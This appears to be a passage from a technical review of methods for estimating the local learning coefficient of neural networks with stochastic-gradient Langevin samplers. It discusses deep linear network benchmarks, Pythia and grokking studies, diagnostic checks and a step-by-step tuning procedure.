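An exactly flat direction adds 1 to D. It also adds 1 to S while the chain is still spreading along it, or 1 to the last term once the pull has stopped the spreading. The contributions cancel in both cases, so the estimate does not depend on how far the chain has moved along flat directions. A weakly curved direction should count toward the estimate, but its contributions also cancel if the run ends while the chain is still spreading along it, so a short run measures only the directions in which the loss has already confined the chain.

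This may partly explain why SGLD is accurate at the less degenerate points in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark. They build each layer with nonzero singular values between 1/e and e, so if the inputs have unit variance, every nonzero curvature is at least 0.037, and the shallowest curved direction relaxes in about 7,500 steps at ε = 10⁻⁷. Trained networks have no such lower limit on their curvatures.

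The calculation does not cover losses that mix different powers, as most networks' losses do. It also does not show what happens where families of minima cross. The curvature there changes as the chain moves along a flat direction, so the distance it travels affects the estimate. It is still unknown what determines the effective support, the region that a chain explores. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that convergence proofs may be possible for bounded weight spaces, but their own runs have no boundary. They also point to a 2017 analysis of SGLD near local minima, which studies how the algorithm finds and escapes minima during optimisation. Explaining LLC estimates would require a similar local analysis of the average loss around a minimum, for runs of finite length.

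## Tests on deep linear networks with known answers

Mathematicians have worked out exact LLCs for deep linear networks (DLNs), which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, so researchers can check a sampler's estimates against the true values. Hitchcock and Hoogland used these networks to test five samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD gave accurate estimates over the widest range of step sizes on large networks, but SGHMC and SGNHT did best on small ones.

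### Why exact answers exist

Let W be the product of a network's N weight matrices and B the matrix that the network should learn. If the inputs vary in every direction, the population loss lies between two positive multiples of ‖W − B‖², the sum of the squared entries of W − B. Constant multiples do not change the exponent λ, so the LLC depends only on how fast the volume of weights with ‖W − B‖² < δ shrinks as δ goes to zero.

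The weights with W = B usually do not form a single smooth surface. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, divide this set by rank into smooth pieces of different dimensions. Larger pieces can meet along smaller ones, and the network is most degenerate where many pieces meet.

Resolution of singularities, the general method for finding an exact LLC, is too hard for most models. DLNs are easier because of their symmetry. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves W unchanged, and changing the coordinates of the inputs or outputs leaves λ unchanged. Two networks of the same shape are equivalent under these operations whenever every product of consecutive layers has the same rank in both, so each architecture has only finitely many cases.

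*Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) calculates the codimension of the set of optimal weights, which is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set's largest piece. The smallest LLC in the set is half this codimension. Where the set is smooth, this is the rule that each curved direction adds 1/2 to the LLC. At a crossing, the LLC is half the codimension of the largest piece that passes through it, so the crossing itself does not lower the LLC further.

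Miki Aoyagi published an explicit formula for the smallest LLC in 2024, which Hitchcock and Hoogland restate. When every layer has H inputs and H outputs and B has rank r, it simplifies to

λ = (2rH − r²)/2 + (N + 1)Δ²/(4N) + q(N − q)/(4N),

where Δ = H − r and q is the remainder when Δ is divided by N.

The first term comes from the Hessian, which has 2rH − r² nonzero eigenvalues at the most degenerate optimal weights, each adding 1/2. The other two terms come from the parts of the layers not needed to represent the target. In suitable coordinates these are N blocks of size Δ × Δ, all equal to zero at w₀. The loss depends on these blocks only through their product, so it is flat to second order in all their weights.

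For a target of zero, the formula gives H²/2 with one layer, about 3H²/8 with two, and close to H²/4 with many, as long as the layers are much wider than the network is deep. Each extra layer adds H² weights but lowers λ. Furman and Lau plotted exact values for random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found the same decline. When the layers have different widths, the part of λ that comes from the unused blocks does not depend on the order of the widths, which Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call surprising.

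### The smallest case, worked by hand

Take two 2 × 2 layers and a target of rank 1. The network has eight weights, so a non-degenerate minimum would have λ = 4. In the formula N = 2, H = 2, r = 1, Δ = 1 and q = 1, which gives

λ = 3/2 + 3/8 + 1/8 = 2.

A direct calculation agrees. Suppose that B has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and that both layers equal B at w₀. Now move all eight weights slightly. The top-left, top-right and bottom-left entries of W − B each change in proportion to the movement, so they can serve as three coordinates x, y and z. Let u and v be the bottom-right entries of the two layers. When x, y and z are zero, the bottom-right entry of W − B is uv times a factor close to 1. The loss therefore behaves like

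x² + y² + z² + u²v².

The first three terms add 3/2. The last term has λ = 1/2, as shown in the first section of this report, so the total is 2. The other three directions are exactly flat.

If one of the layers has rank 2 instead, its bottom-right entry can be nonzero at w₀. Then u²v² becomes an ordinary quadratic in the other entry, which also adds 1/2. Both kinds of point have λ = 2 and differ only in multiplicity, which is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere.

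With three units per layer and a target of rank 1, the formula gives λ = 4 at points where both layers have rank 1. If one layer is invertible, changes to the other can move W in any of its nine directions, so the loss curves in nine directions and λ = 9/2 = 4.5.

The gap is larger in deeper networks. A network with five layers of 40 units each has 8,000 weights. If the target has rank 10, λ is 350 + 270 = 620 at the most degenerate point, where every layer has rank 10. If one layer has rank 10 and the other four are invertible, λ is 40²/2 = 800. Both values are far below 4,000, which is λ at a non-degenerate minimum.

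### Special and generic test points

The revised benchmark uses two kinds of starting weights. *Special* points are the most degenerate optimal weights for their target. The program draws a depth, one width H for all layers and a rank r between 0 and H/2, and sets every layer to a diagonal matrix with r ones. It then hides this structure by changing the coordinates between layers with the random rotations and stretches described earlier. This does not change the LLC, so Aoyagi's formula still gives its value. Hitchcock and Hoogland kept the stretch mild so that long products of layers would stay numerically stable.

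*Generic* points are usually less degenerate. To generate one, the program gives each layer its own random rank between 1 and H, shuffles the layer's rows and columns, and applies the same kind of coordinate change. It starts again if the product of the layers is zero.

Aoyagi's formula does not apply to generic points, because they need not have the smallest LLC for their target. For these points, the program records the rank of every product of consecutive layers, then solves a series of integer optimisation problems to find every large piece of the solution set that passes through the point. These pieces determine λ. The number of pieces grows so quickly with depth and width that the method works only for networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

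Earlier tests did not separate the two kinds of point. Like the test by Lau and colleagues, the July 2025 version of the benchmark filled the layers with random numbers and set rows or columns to zero in about half of them to lower their rank. It then compared every estimate with the value from Aoyagi's formula, which is the smallest LLC among all optimal weights and may differ from the LLC at w₀. Furman and Lau acknowledged this problem in their own test, saying they expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were.

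In the network with 8,000 weights, the formula gives an LLC of 620 even when only one layer has low rank and the true value is 800. A perfect sampler would then appear to overestimate the LLC by 29 per cent. The revised benchmark avoids this error, so its results deserve more weight where the two versions differ.

### The design, and a noisy baseline

The benchmark compares SGLD, RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT on networks of four sizes, with roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. Each test uses 100 random networks, with one chain of 50,000 steps per network and the other settings described earlier. In the 2025 version, 100 runs took about 7 GPU hours at the largest size (about four minutes per estimate) and 0.9 GPU hours at the smallest (about half a minute per estimate).

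The benchmark computes its baseline loss on a single minibatch, and the LLC estimate multiplies any error in that loss by nβ ≈ 72,400. At w₀ the network's predictions are exact, so the minibatch loss is the squared label noise, summed over the H outputs and averaged over the batch. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the baseline has a standard deviation of σ²√(2H/m), where m is the batch size.

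The 2025 version set σ to 1/2, but the revised version does not list its value. The table shows this report's own figures for the resulting error for special points with a target rank of H/4, assuming σ is 1/2.

| Layers × width | Weights | Exact LLC | Baseline error in λ̂ | Error as a share of the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 40 | 8,000 | 620 | 7,200 | 12 times |
| 5 × 140 | 98,000 | 7,600 | 14,000 | 1.8 times |
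| 5 × 440 | 970,000 | 75,000 | 24,000 | 32% |
| 5 × 1,400 | 9.8 million | 760,000 | 43,000 | 6% |
| 20 × 2,200 | 97 million | 1.8 million | 54,000 | 3% |

The baseline error hardly matters at the two largest sizes. At 100,000 weights, it would exceed the LLC in a single run, though averaging over 100 networks reduces it tenfold. This could be one reason the differences between samplers were least clear at that size.

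An error of 12 times the LLC would hide every pattern on the networks with about 10,000 weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland do see consistent patterns there, so those runs probably used much less label noise, or a better baseline than the paper describes. With σ = 0.05, the error for the 8,000-weight network would be 72, or 12 per cent of its LLC. Furman and Lau avoided the problem by using noiseless labels, which make the loss at w₀ exactly zero.

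### Accuracy across step sizes

For each sampler and step size, Hitchcock and Hoogland plot the average relative error over the networks. The 2025 version defines this error as (λ̂ − λ)/λ, so a positive value means an overestimate. The appendix of the revised version instead uses (λ − λ̂)/λ, which reverses the sign and affects comparisons between plots from the two versions.

At the special points, the adaptive samplers RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other three. Their advantage was clearest in networks with 1 million and 10 million weights. At 100 million they were still the best, but by a smaller margin, and at 100,000 they only appeared better. The 2025 version had used the 100-million-weight networks as its main example of the adaptive samplers performing better.

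In practice, having a wide range of step sizes that give accurate estimates matters more than the lowest error a sampler can reach, because nobody can tune a sampler against the true LLC of an ordinary network. If the range is narrow, a small mistake in the step size can make the estimate inaccurate.

The benchmark also counts runs that ended in NaN, the value a computer returns when a calculation has overflowed. Plain SGLD's near-zero average errors came at step sizes where many runs failed. Those averages include only the networks whose runs did not fail, which are probably the ones with gentler curvature. A fair comparison therefore has to consider the error and the failure rate together. The plots of average error against spread partly account for failures by leaving out any step size at which 10 per cent or more of the runs failed. On those plots, the adaptive samplers combined low error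 and low spread better than the other three.

When RMSPropSGLD's step size is above a certain point, its loss traces show large spikes and its estimates jump to values orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland count these clear signs that the step size is too large as an advantage over AdamSGLD, which doesn't show them.

### Order preservation

Researchers often care more about whether the LLC rises or falls during training than about its exact value. The benchmark therefore reports an *order preservation rate*, the share of pairs of networks that a sampler's estimates put in the right order. On the larger networks, the adaptive samplers kept this rate high over a wider range of step sizes. The rate was already good at step sizes too small for accurate estimates, which is expected if small steps lower all the estimates by a similar proportion.

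Ordering these networks by LLC is easier than the comparisons researchers make in practice. The LLC of a DLN grows roughly with the square of its width, and the benchmark draws the widths at random. If the networks have 20 layers, widths between 100 and 1,000 and target ranks between zero and half the width, sorting them by width alone would put about 95 per cent of pairs in the right order. A high order preservation rate therefore does not show that a sampler can detect a change of a few per cent in LLC between two checkpoints of the same network.

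Furman and Lau ran a test closer to that use. They trained small DLNs from weights close to zero, a setting in which the loss falls in stages as the network learns a matrix of increasing rank. LLC estimates from plain SGLD rose each time the loss fell to a new stage. For each estimate, they generated the labels from the checkpoint itself so that the checkpoint was an exact minimum. This is possible for any network, but the quantity estimated is then no longer the LLC of the original task. The test did not include adaptive samplers.

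### Small networks, where other samplers do better

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic points on networks small enough for both calculations. For each sampler and each kind of point, they used the step size with the best average accuracy, which differed between the two kinds only for SGHMC. Every sampler's estimates varied more at special points than at generic ones.

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
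|---|---|---|
| SGHMC | accurate | accurate, with less spread |
| SGNHT | accurate | accurate, with less spread |
| SGLD | too low, with more spread | about as good as SGHMC and SGNHT |
| RMSPropSGLD | about right or slightly too high | systematically too high |
| AdamSGLD | about right or slightly too high | systematically too high |

SGHMC and SGNHT had the best overall results. The entries for the adaptive samplers at special points are vague because the revised paper is inconsistent. According to its text, the overestimation seems absent there, but the plot captions report mild overestimation.

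Choosing the step size whose estimates best match the true answers also favors step sizes at which errors happen to cancel. This could plausibly happen with SGHMC and SGNHT if the code has the same noise error as their printed versions.

The formula suggests why SGLD underestimates at special points. In the 8,000-weight example, 270 of the 620 comes from the unused blocks, which start at zero. The loss there is the squared size of a product of five matrices, so it grows as the tenth power of how far their weights have moved. If the inputs have variance 1, I roughly calculate that each weight has to spread by about 0.074 before the loss in these blocks reaches its proper level. SGLD with ε = 10⁻⁷ needs about 55,000 steps for this, more than the whole run. When the weights have spread only half as far, the loss in these blocks is about a thousandth of its proper level.

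Wider networks need a smaller spread, because each entry of the product sums over many more paths. With five layers of 1,400 units, a spread of 0.018 is enough, and SGLD reaches it in about 16,000 steps even at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸. This helps explain how Furman and Lau got accurate SGLD estimates at 10 million and 100 million weights with that step size. SGLD's weakness on small special networks may therefore not carry over to large ones, where instability seems to be the bigger problem.

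Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain the overestimation at generic points. If the dropped correction term Γ is the cause, as suggested earlier, the size of the effect depends on the label noise σ. At σ = 1/2, leaving Γ out would raise an estimate by only about 1 per cent. At σ = 0.05, the value that would make the baseline tolerable in small networks, it could raise the estimate by up to about 50 per cent, although the delay in the running average would reduce this. Publishing σ for these runs would therefore help confirm the idea or rule it out.

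These tests cover both special and generic points in small networks, but only special points in large ones. Nobody knows whether the adaptive samplers also overestimate at generic points in networks of 100 million weights, and the exact calculation is too computationally demanding to test this directly.

### Why a diagonal preconditioner helps after random rotations

Because of the random rotations, RMSPropSGLD should give each layer roughly one step size, so any advantage must come from differences between layers and between networks, or from the limit on sudden large gradients.

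We can estimate those differences by ignoring the mild stretches and assuming that the inputs have variance 1. At a special point, the average curvature along a weight is then 2r/H in the first and last layers and 2(r/H)² in the layers between them. Under RMSProp's square-root rule, steps in the middle layers are about three times as long as steps in the outer layers when the target rank is a tenth of the width. Middle-layer steps are ten times as long in a network with r/H = 1/20 as in one with r/H = 1/2.

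Plain SGLD has to use one step size for all 100 networks in a test. Low-rank targets benefit from longer steps because more of their LLC comes from the unused blocks, where the chain has to travel some distance before the loss rises. In a five-layer network, the unused blocks contribute about 17 per cent of the LLC at r/H = 1/2 and 85 per cent at r/H = 1/20. A low-rank target also has fewer steep directions, so longer steps cause less total error from minibatch noise.

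The steepest direction moves all the layers together, and its curvature is about N times that of a single layer. The gradients of individual weights do not reflect this, so RMSProp takes roughly the same size steps in a deep network as in a shallow one with the same r/H, which puts the deep network closer to the stability limit.

Some evidence suggests that the most important thing is to match the step to each network and layer. Furman and Lau had to reduce SGLD's step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks of up to about 10,000 weights to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those of 10 million or more. Even within one size class, a measure of step-size error varied widely between networks, which they attribute to differences in local geometry. In their ReLU rescaling test, mentioned earlier, they set the preconditioner by hand, mostly with one number per layer, and the estimates stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude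 of rescaling.

The limit on sudden large gradients, which SGLD and the two momentum samplers lack, probably helps too. The benchmark does not separate its effect from that of the scaling, but running SGLD with one fixed step size per layer, set from the average gradient size, would. If that run matched RMSPropSGLD's accuracy but still overflowed more often, it would suggest that the scaling accounts for the accuracy and the limit accounts for the stability.

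The rotations may also make the benchmark understate how well diagonal preconditioners work in practice. Training does not rotate weights at random, so steep directions in real networks may line up with individual weights more often than they do here. RMSPropSGLD was also more stable than SGLD on the small language model that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested, though that model's exact LLC is unknown.

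### Kinds of degeneracy the benchmark leaves out

Hitchcock and Hoogland caution that DLNs are only one class of degenerate model and may not show every kind of degeneracy. The codimension result gives a specific reason for this caution, since λ in a DLN is always half the codimension of a piece of the solution set. Low LLCs in DLNs therefore come from many flat directions and large pieces that meet at w₀.

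Other models can have flatter minima than this. The loss w⁴ has a single minimum at zero, with codimension 1, but its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. No DLN has an LLC below half the codimension, so a sampler could pass every test in the benchmark and still give the wrong answer for a minimum like that of w⁴.

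## Use on transformers, and how runs are tuned and checked

Nobody can calculate the exact LLC of a trained transformer, so researchers judge an estimate by whether it stays about the same when the settings change and whether it agrees with an independent measurement. Both checks give weaker evidence than comparing the estimate with the true value, which is possible for deep linear networks.

### One attention head in a small transformer

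Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether their benchmark results carry over to a language model. They trained a four-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens on filtered text from the Pile, a large public dataset. They estimated the LLC of individual heads at checkpoints throughout training. For each estimate, the sampler changed only that head's weights and held the rest of the network fixed. Each head has about 33,000 weights, so its LLC cannot exceed about 16,400.

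One experiment compared SGLD and RMSPropSGLD at step sizes of 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³, with results plotted for the second head in the third layer. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves of LLC against training time over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD did, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. Each curve took about 15 minutes on one Google TPU chip.

If two step sizes give different answers for the same head, at least one answer is wrong, so the test is evidence against SGLD at these settings. It is much weaker evidence for RMSPropSGLD, because a sampler that is biased, for example because it omits the correction term Γ, can also give similar answers at different step sizes.

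The choice of step sizes also matters, because the same ε gives the two samplers different actual steps. SGLD might have been stable at some step sizes below 10⁻⁴. Hitchcock and Hoogland swept many step sizes for each sampler in the benchmark on deep linear networks, so that evidence is stronger than the result for one head.

### The Pythia estimates

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest models with published LLC estimates. The estimates are for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order. The sampler was RMSPropSGLD, which is called pSGLD in the methods section, although the term "SGLD chains" appears in the list of settings.

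Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, whereas the benchmark used γ = 1 and nβ of about 72,400. They ran four chains of 200 steps, or 100 steps for models with at least a billion weights, with minibatches of 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU.

To check the estimates, they measured how far each checkpoint could be compressed. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5. This critical number rose almost linearly with the LLC estimate over large parts of training, with R² of at least 0.98 in the ranges they fitted. Cruder rounding gave worse fits. When they compressed the weight matrices by factorisation instead, the critical size also mostly rose with the LLC, but it levelled off late in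 training for the largest model.

This is useful evidence that the estimates track something real, but the R² value overstates its strength. Within each model, both quantities mostly rise during training, and any two measures that do so would correlate. Urdshals and colleagues also left some checkpoints out of the fits. Their theory predicts that the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, should be linear in the LLC. The fits use the number of levels itself, though the two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

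Urdshals and colleagues report that their estimates change with nβ, and that the theoretical choice β = 1/log n does not give stable estimates in their settings. They also list as a problem that their estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends Watanabe's theorem to any β that tends to zero while nβ tends to infinity, which allows more freedom in choosing β. But the result still concerns large nβ, and an nβ of 30 is not large for a model whose estimated LLC is in the hundreds.

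### What so short a chain measures

At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by 3.3. Urdshals and colleagues average the loss over tokens, so this rise cuts the probability of the correct next token to about 1/28 of its former value (as a geometric average). The rise is also more than six times the 0.5 that they allow in the compression tests. The sampled models no longer work well and are far from the limit of small excess loss that defines the LLC.

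This probably also explains why the estimates are in the hundreds at every model size. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, and a trained model has a loss of perhaps 2 to 3, so the loss cannot rise by much more than 8 unless the sampled models become confidently wrong. Multiplying a rise of 8 by 30 gives an estimate of 240, regardless of how many weights the model has.

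The learning rates support the same reading. The table lists them alongside a rough calculation of how far the chain gets in an exactly flat direction, where only the Gaussian pull acts. The calculation assumes that the learning rate is the step size ε, and that the running average v starts at 1 with a decay rate of 0.99, as in the versions described earlier. Urdshals and colleagues don't give v's starting value or decay rate.

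| Model size (weights) | Learning rate | Steps | Learning rate × number of weights | Relaxation times completed in a flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 10⁻³ | 200 | 14,000 | 52 |
| 31 and 70 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 9,300 and 21,000 | 16 |
| 160 and 410 million | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 16,000 and 41,000 | 5 |
| 1 and 1.4 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 30,000 and 42,000 | 0.6 |
| 2.8 billion | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28,000 | 0.2 |
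| 6.9 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 21,000 | 0.06 |

The learning rate falls by a factor of more than 300 from the smallest model to the largest, but its product with the number of weights stays within a factor of five. That product determines the total squared size of the noise injected in one step, so every model gets a similar amount of noise in total. This is another reason to expect similar rises in loss.

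In the small models, the chain has time to settle. The contribution of a direction with curvature a is then

(1/2) · 30a / (30a + 300),

which reaches half its proper value only at a = 10. In the benchmark the corresponding curvature is about 0.000014. Directions with much less curvature than 10 add about a/20 each, so their combined contribution is proportional to the sum of their curvatures, which does not affect the true LLC.

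In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the chain stops long before it settles. Only directions with curvature above about 75 come close to their final spread, and the others again contribute in proportion to their curvature. Both calculations treat the loss as quadratic, which is doubtful when it rises by 3.3 per token, so they are only a guide. They suggest that the Pythia estimates mostly measure how sensitive the loss is to perturbations of the weights. This would explain why the estimates track compressibility so well, since rounding the weights is also a perturbation.

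The preconditioner probably did little in the smallest model. At a learning rate of 10⁻³ and γ = 300, the Gaussian pull alone makes the chain unstable once G exceeds 13. Weights with tiny gradients would pass that limit if v fully adapted to them. Either v was still falling from its starting value when the chain ended, or the stability constant s was at least about 0.075. Either way, weights with small gradients had nearly equal steps, much as in plain SGLD.

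If the chain only added equal Gaussian noise to every weight, the LLC estimates should closely match the model's tolerance for such noise. Urdshals and colleagues measured that tolerance directly and found no simple relation with the LLC estimate, which they suspect is because the size of the weights changes during training. When they made the noise proportional to each weight, tolerance mostly fell as the LLC estimate rose, as expected. So the drift or the preconditioner may affect the estimates after all.

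The small nβ keeps the bias from minibatch noise small in these runs. The ratio of minibatch error to discretisation error was about 145 in the benchmark. Here it is 30/32 if the tokens in each text are completely correlated, and less if they are not. A larger nβ would bring the chain closer to the minimum but would increase that bias.

### Comparing checkpoints of one network

Most applications track how the estimate changes as one network trains, so a constant relative error does no harm. But an error that varies with the geometry can produce a false trend. Two studies of small networks show what the method can do and where this risk arises.

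*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* used a preconditioned sampler to estimate the LLC of a deep convolutional network that moves a mouse to cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner. The network first learns to move up or left with equal probability, then to head for the corner and take the cheese if it is on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, the regret falls sharply and the LLC estimate rises sharply. The theory predicts this, because a more precise policy should occupy less volume in weight space.

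Across 25 runs, the estimate for the first phase was 28.4 ± 5.7. A change of a few units in a single run is therefore within the variation between runs, but the jumps between phases are steep and recur. In every run, the estimate drifted slowly downward during the last phase, while the policy and the regret barely changed. The study attributes this drift to changes in how the weights represent the same policy. A slow change in curvature could also cause it, since several of the sampler's errors depend on curvature. Repeating a few checkpoints at half the step size would help distinguish these explanations.

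The early phases also raise a theoretical difficulty. They are plateaus where a better policy exists, so they are not global minima of the regret, and the theorem for sampled data then needs an extra condition that may not hold. The study's estimator targets a version that uses the exact regret, which doesn't need this condition. The exact regret is easy to compute because the grid has only 14,520 states.

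In their grokking study, Cullen and colleagues also compared estimates with theory. For a network with one hidden layer of K units that adds numbers modulo a prime p, they derived an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 at a typical solution. The estimate for the trained network grew linearly with both p and K. This is a rare comparison with theory outside deep linear networks, but it tests only the trend, so an estimate wrong by a constant factor would pass. The formula also describes a nearly non-degenerate network. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, it gives 80,896, which is only 512 below half the number of weights. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how samplers behave at strongly degenerate minima.

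Cullen and colleagues' most informative result for samplers compares the LLC estimate with the Hessian trace. Minibatch noise in plain SGLD adds an error proportional to this trace, so an LLC curve that follows the trace is suspect. Averaged over 100 runs with p = 53, the LLC estimate and the trace rose and fell together until the end of the grokking phase. The estimate then kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. An estimate dominated by minibatch noise would have risen with the trace, so in the late phase, at least, the estimate measures something other than sharpness.

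These samplers are also used to estimate other local quantities, such as the susceptibilities mentioned in the first section and Bayesian influence functions, which trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Sampling errors matter more when the quantity is a covariance of two losses. Near a quadratic minimum, if a chain's variance is 10 per cent too large, the LLC estimate will be 10 per cent too high, but a covariance of losses will be 21 per cent too high.

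### Which errors show in the loss trace

RMSPropSGLD's failures on deep linear networks, described earlier, are easy to notice, which Hitchcock and Hoogland count as an advantage over AdamSGLD. On the attention head, RMSPropSGLD also failed visibly at large step sizes, returning NaN values, while they report that SGLD can return plausible but wrong values there.

The comparison with AdamSGLD is convincing because it uses many networks whose LLC is known. The comparison with SGLD is weaker. Many SGLD runs on deep linear networks ended in NaN, which is a visible failure, and only the attention-head test supports the claim that SGLD fails without visible signs.

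A plausible reason that runs with RMSProp fail suddenly is that many weights reach their stability limit at nearly the same ε. RMSProp narrows the spread of curvatures when they line up with individual weights, and it gives all weights with negligible gradients the same large step. In plain SGLD, the few steepest directions become unstable first. In a nonlinear network, the weights may bounce around along these directions at a moderately higher loss without overflowing, and the loss trace then looks normal.

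A user cannot judge the errors at smaller ε from an obvious failure at large ε. On small networks at generic points, RMSPropSGLD overestimated the LLC even at its most accurate step size. The table lists the main errors and what a user would see for each.

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Sign in the loss trace |
|---|---|---|
| Step size beyond the stability limit | huge or NaN | spikes or overflow, though not always |
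| Minibatch noise | too high | none |
| Omitted correction term Γ | usually too high with RMSProp | none |
| Run too short | too low | an upward slope, often too slight to see |
| Gaussian pull too strong | too low | none |
| Starting weights not at a minimum | too low or negative | loss falls below its starting value |

### Temperature and variance checks

A cheap calculation can reveal several of the errors that leave no sign in the trace. Let x again be the displacement from w₀, and U the negative logarithm of the target density. Integration by parts shows that the average of x · ∇U over the target distribution equals d, the number of weights. So the quantity

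T = (1/d) · average of x · (β̃g + γx)

should be 1. Physicists call it a configurational temperature. The sampler already computes the vector in brackets at each step, so the check needs only one more inner product. The minibatch error in g is independent of x and averages out.

In a single direction with curvature 1, plain SGLD at the benchmark's settings and ε = 10⁻⁵ would give T = 33, because minibatch noise spreads the chain far too widely. At curvature 0.01, it would give T = 1.26. RMSPropSGLD would give T = 2 if dropping the correction term had its worst-case effect. T is far below 1 when a chain has barely begun to spread. For example, it is about 0.005 after 50,000 steps in a flat direction at ε = 10⁻⁷.

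Averaging T over the whole network can hide errors of opposite sign. If a tenth of the directions are at T = 10 and the rest have hardly moved, the average is about 1. Calculating T separately for each layer helps, but steep and flat directions within a layer can still cancel. Samplers with momentum allow a second check, on the average squared momentum. This check is of little use for SGNHT because its thermostat adjusts the friction to keep that quantity at its target.

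The loss part of the same inner product gives a second estimate of the LLC. For a quadratic loss, x · ∇L is twice the excess loss, so half the average of β̃ x · g should equal λ̂. This estimate needs no baseline loss. If the ratio of the average of β̃ x · g to λ̂ is well above 2, the loss grows faster than quadratically in the region the chain samples. For w⁴, the ratio is 4.

The variance of the loss gives another estimate of λ for comparison. If the excess loss follows the gamma distribution from the first section, its variance is λ/β̃², so multiplying the variance by β̃² gives λ. Cai's estimator, mentioned earlier, is of this type, and it corrects for noise in the loss evaluations, which would otherwise be much larger than the variance being estimated. For the five-layer network with 8,000 weights and an LLC of 620, the true variance of the loss is about 10⁻⁷. With label noise of 1/2 and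 minibatches of 500, the evaluation noise has a variance of about 10⁻².

Evaluating two independent minibatches at each sampled point and taking the covariance of their losses removes the noise on average. But in this example, getting within 10 per cent of the true variance would take hundreds of billions of samples. First subtracting each minibatch's loss at w₀ would cut this to about 2 million. At nβ = 30, an LLC of 100 corresponds to a variance of 0.11, which is probably larger than the evaluation noise. The variance estimate therefore works best for runs with small nβ.

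Comparing the variance estimate with the usual estimate shows how much the Gaussian pull affects the result. If r is the ratio β̃a/(β̃a + γ) for a direction, that direction adds r/2 to the usual estimate and r²/2 to the variance estimate, so the two agree when r is close to 1. With the Pythia settings and a curvature of 1, a settled chain would give 0.045 and 0.004, which differ by a factor of 11. Neither is close to the true value of 1/2, and the gap between them makes the problem detectable even when the true LLC is unknown.

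### A tuning procedure

Hitchcock and Hoogland, in their study of the attention head, and Cullen and colleagues, in their study of grokking, both used *devinterp*, the LLC library from Timaeus. The library does part of the work, but the user still has to choose the settings. The tests below are ordered by how much computation they need, starting with the least.

1. Check the starting weights. If the average loss falls below its starting value, the network is not at a minimum and the estimate will be too low or negative. Weight decay can cause this, because it balances the pull towards zero against a small slope in the loss. Further training without weight decay would remove the slope, but it also changes the network being measured.

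2. Get an accurate baseline. Urdshals and colleagues average the starting loss over eight minibatches. A more precise method is to compute the loss of each recorded minibatch at w₀ as well and subtract it, at the price of one extra forward pass per recorded step. In the 8,000-weight network, this would cut the baseline error from about 7,200 to about 4 over the 5,000 recorded steps.

3. Choose γ and nβ together. Their ratio γ/nβ is the curvature at which a direction counts for half its proper value. A user who wants to count weakly curved directions needs a small ratio, but at a large nβ minibatch noise forces the step size down and the run becomes longer.

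4. Sweep the step size for two or three values of γ. A grid in which each ε is about three times the last is fine enough, and it should extend until the sampler fails at one end and the estimate has clearly dropped at the other. Each sampler needs its own range of ε.

5. Reject the impossible results. These include NaN, negative values and values above d/2, where d counts only the weights that the sampler moves. In a large network the upper limit is too loose to help. For the largest Pythia model it is about 3.45 billion, while the estimates are in the hundreds. The rise in loss is a better guide there, since a chain that raises the loss by several units per token has left the region where the network works.

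6. Look for a plateau, a range of ε over which the estimate hardly changes, and pick a value inside it. A plateau rules out large errors from the step size, but not an omitted Γ or a strong Gaussian pull. If there is no plateau, errors of opposite sign may cancel at the step size that looks best.

7. Run longer at the chosen settings. If doubling the number of steps raises the estimate, the first run was too short. For RMSPropSGLD, a chain should also be much longer than the warm-up of v, which can take a few thousand steps. Several chains show only how much the estimate varies at random.

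8. Calculate T for each layer. If it is well above 1, reduce ε or use a larger minibatch. If RMSPropSGLD still gives a high value, freeze v after burn-in and repeat the run.

9. Repeat the sweep at several checkpoints, including the one with the sharpest minimum, before choosing a single set of values for all of them. In the grokking experiments the sharpness peaked before the network generalised, so settings tuned only on the final weights could fail in the middle of training.

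After that, the settings have to stay fixed. Urdshals and colleagues use the same values throughout the training of each model, assuming that the unknown effect of nβ does not distort the comparison between checkpoints. They change the learning rate between models, so a difference between two of their models may come from the sampler. Running each network at two or three step sizes would show whether the order of networks of different sizes depends on the step size.

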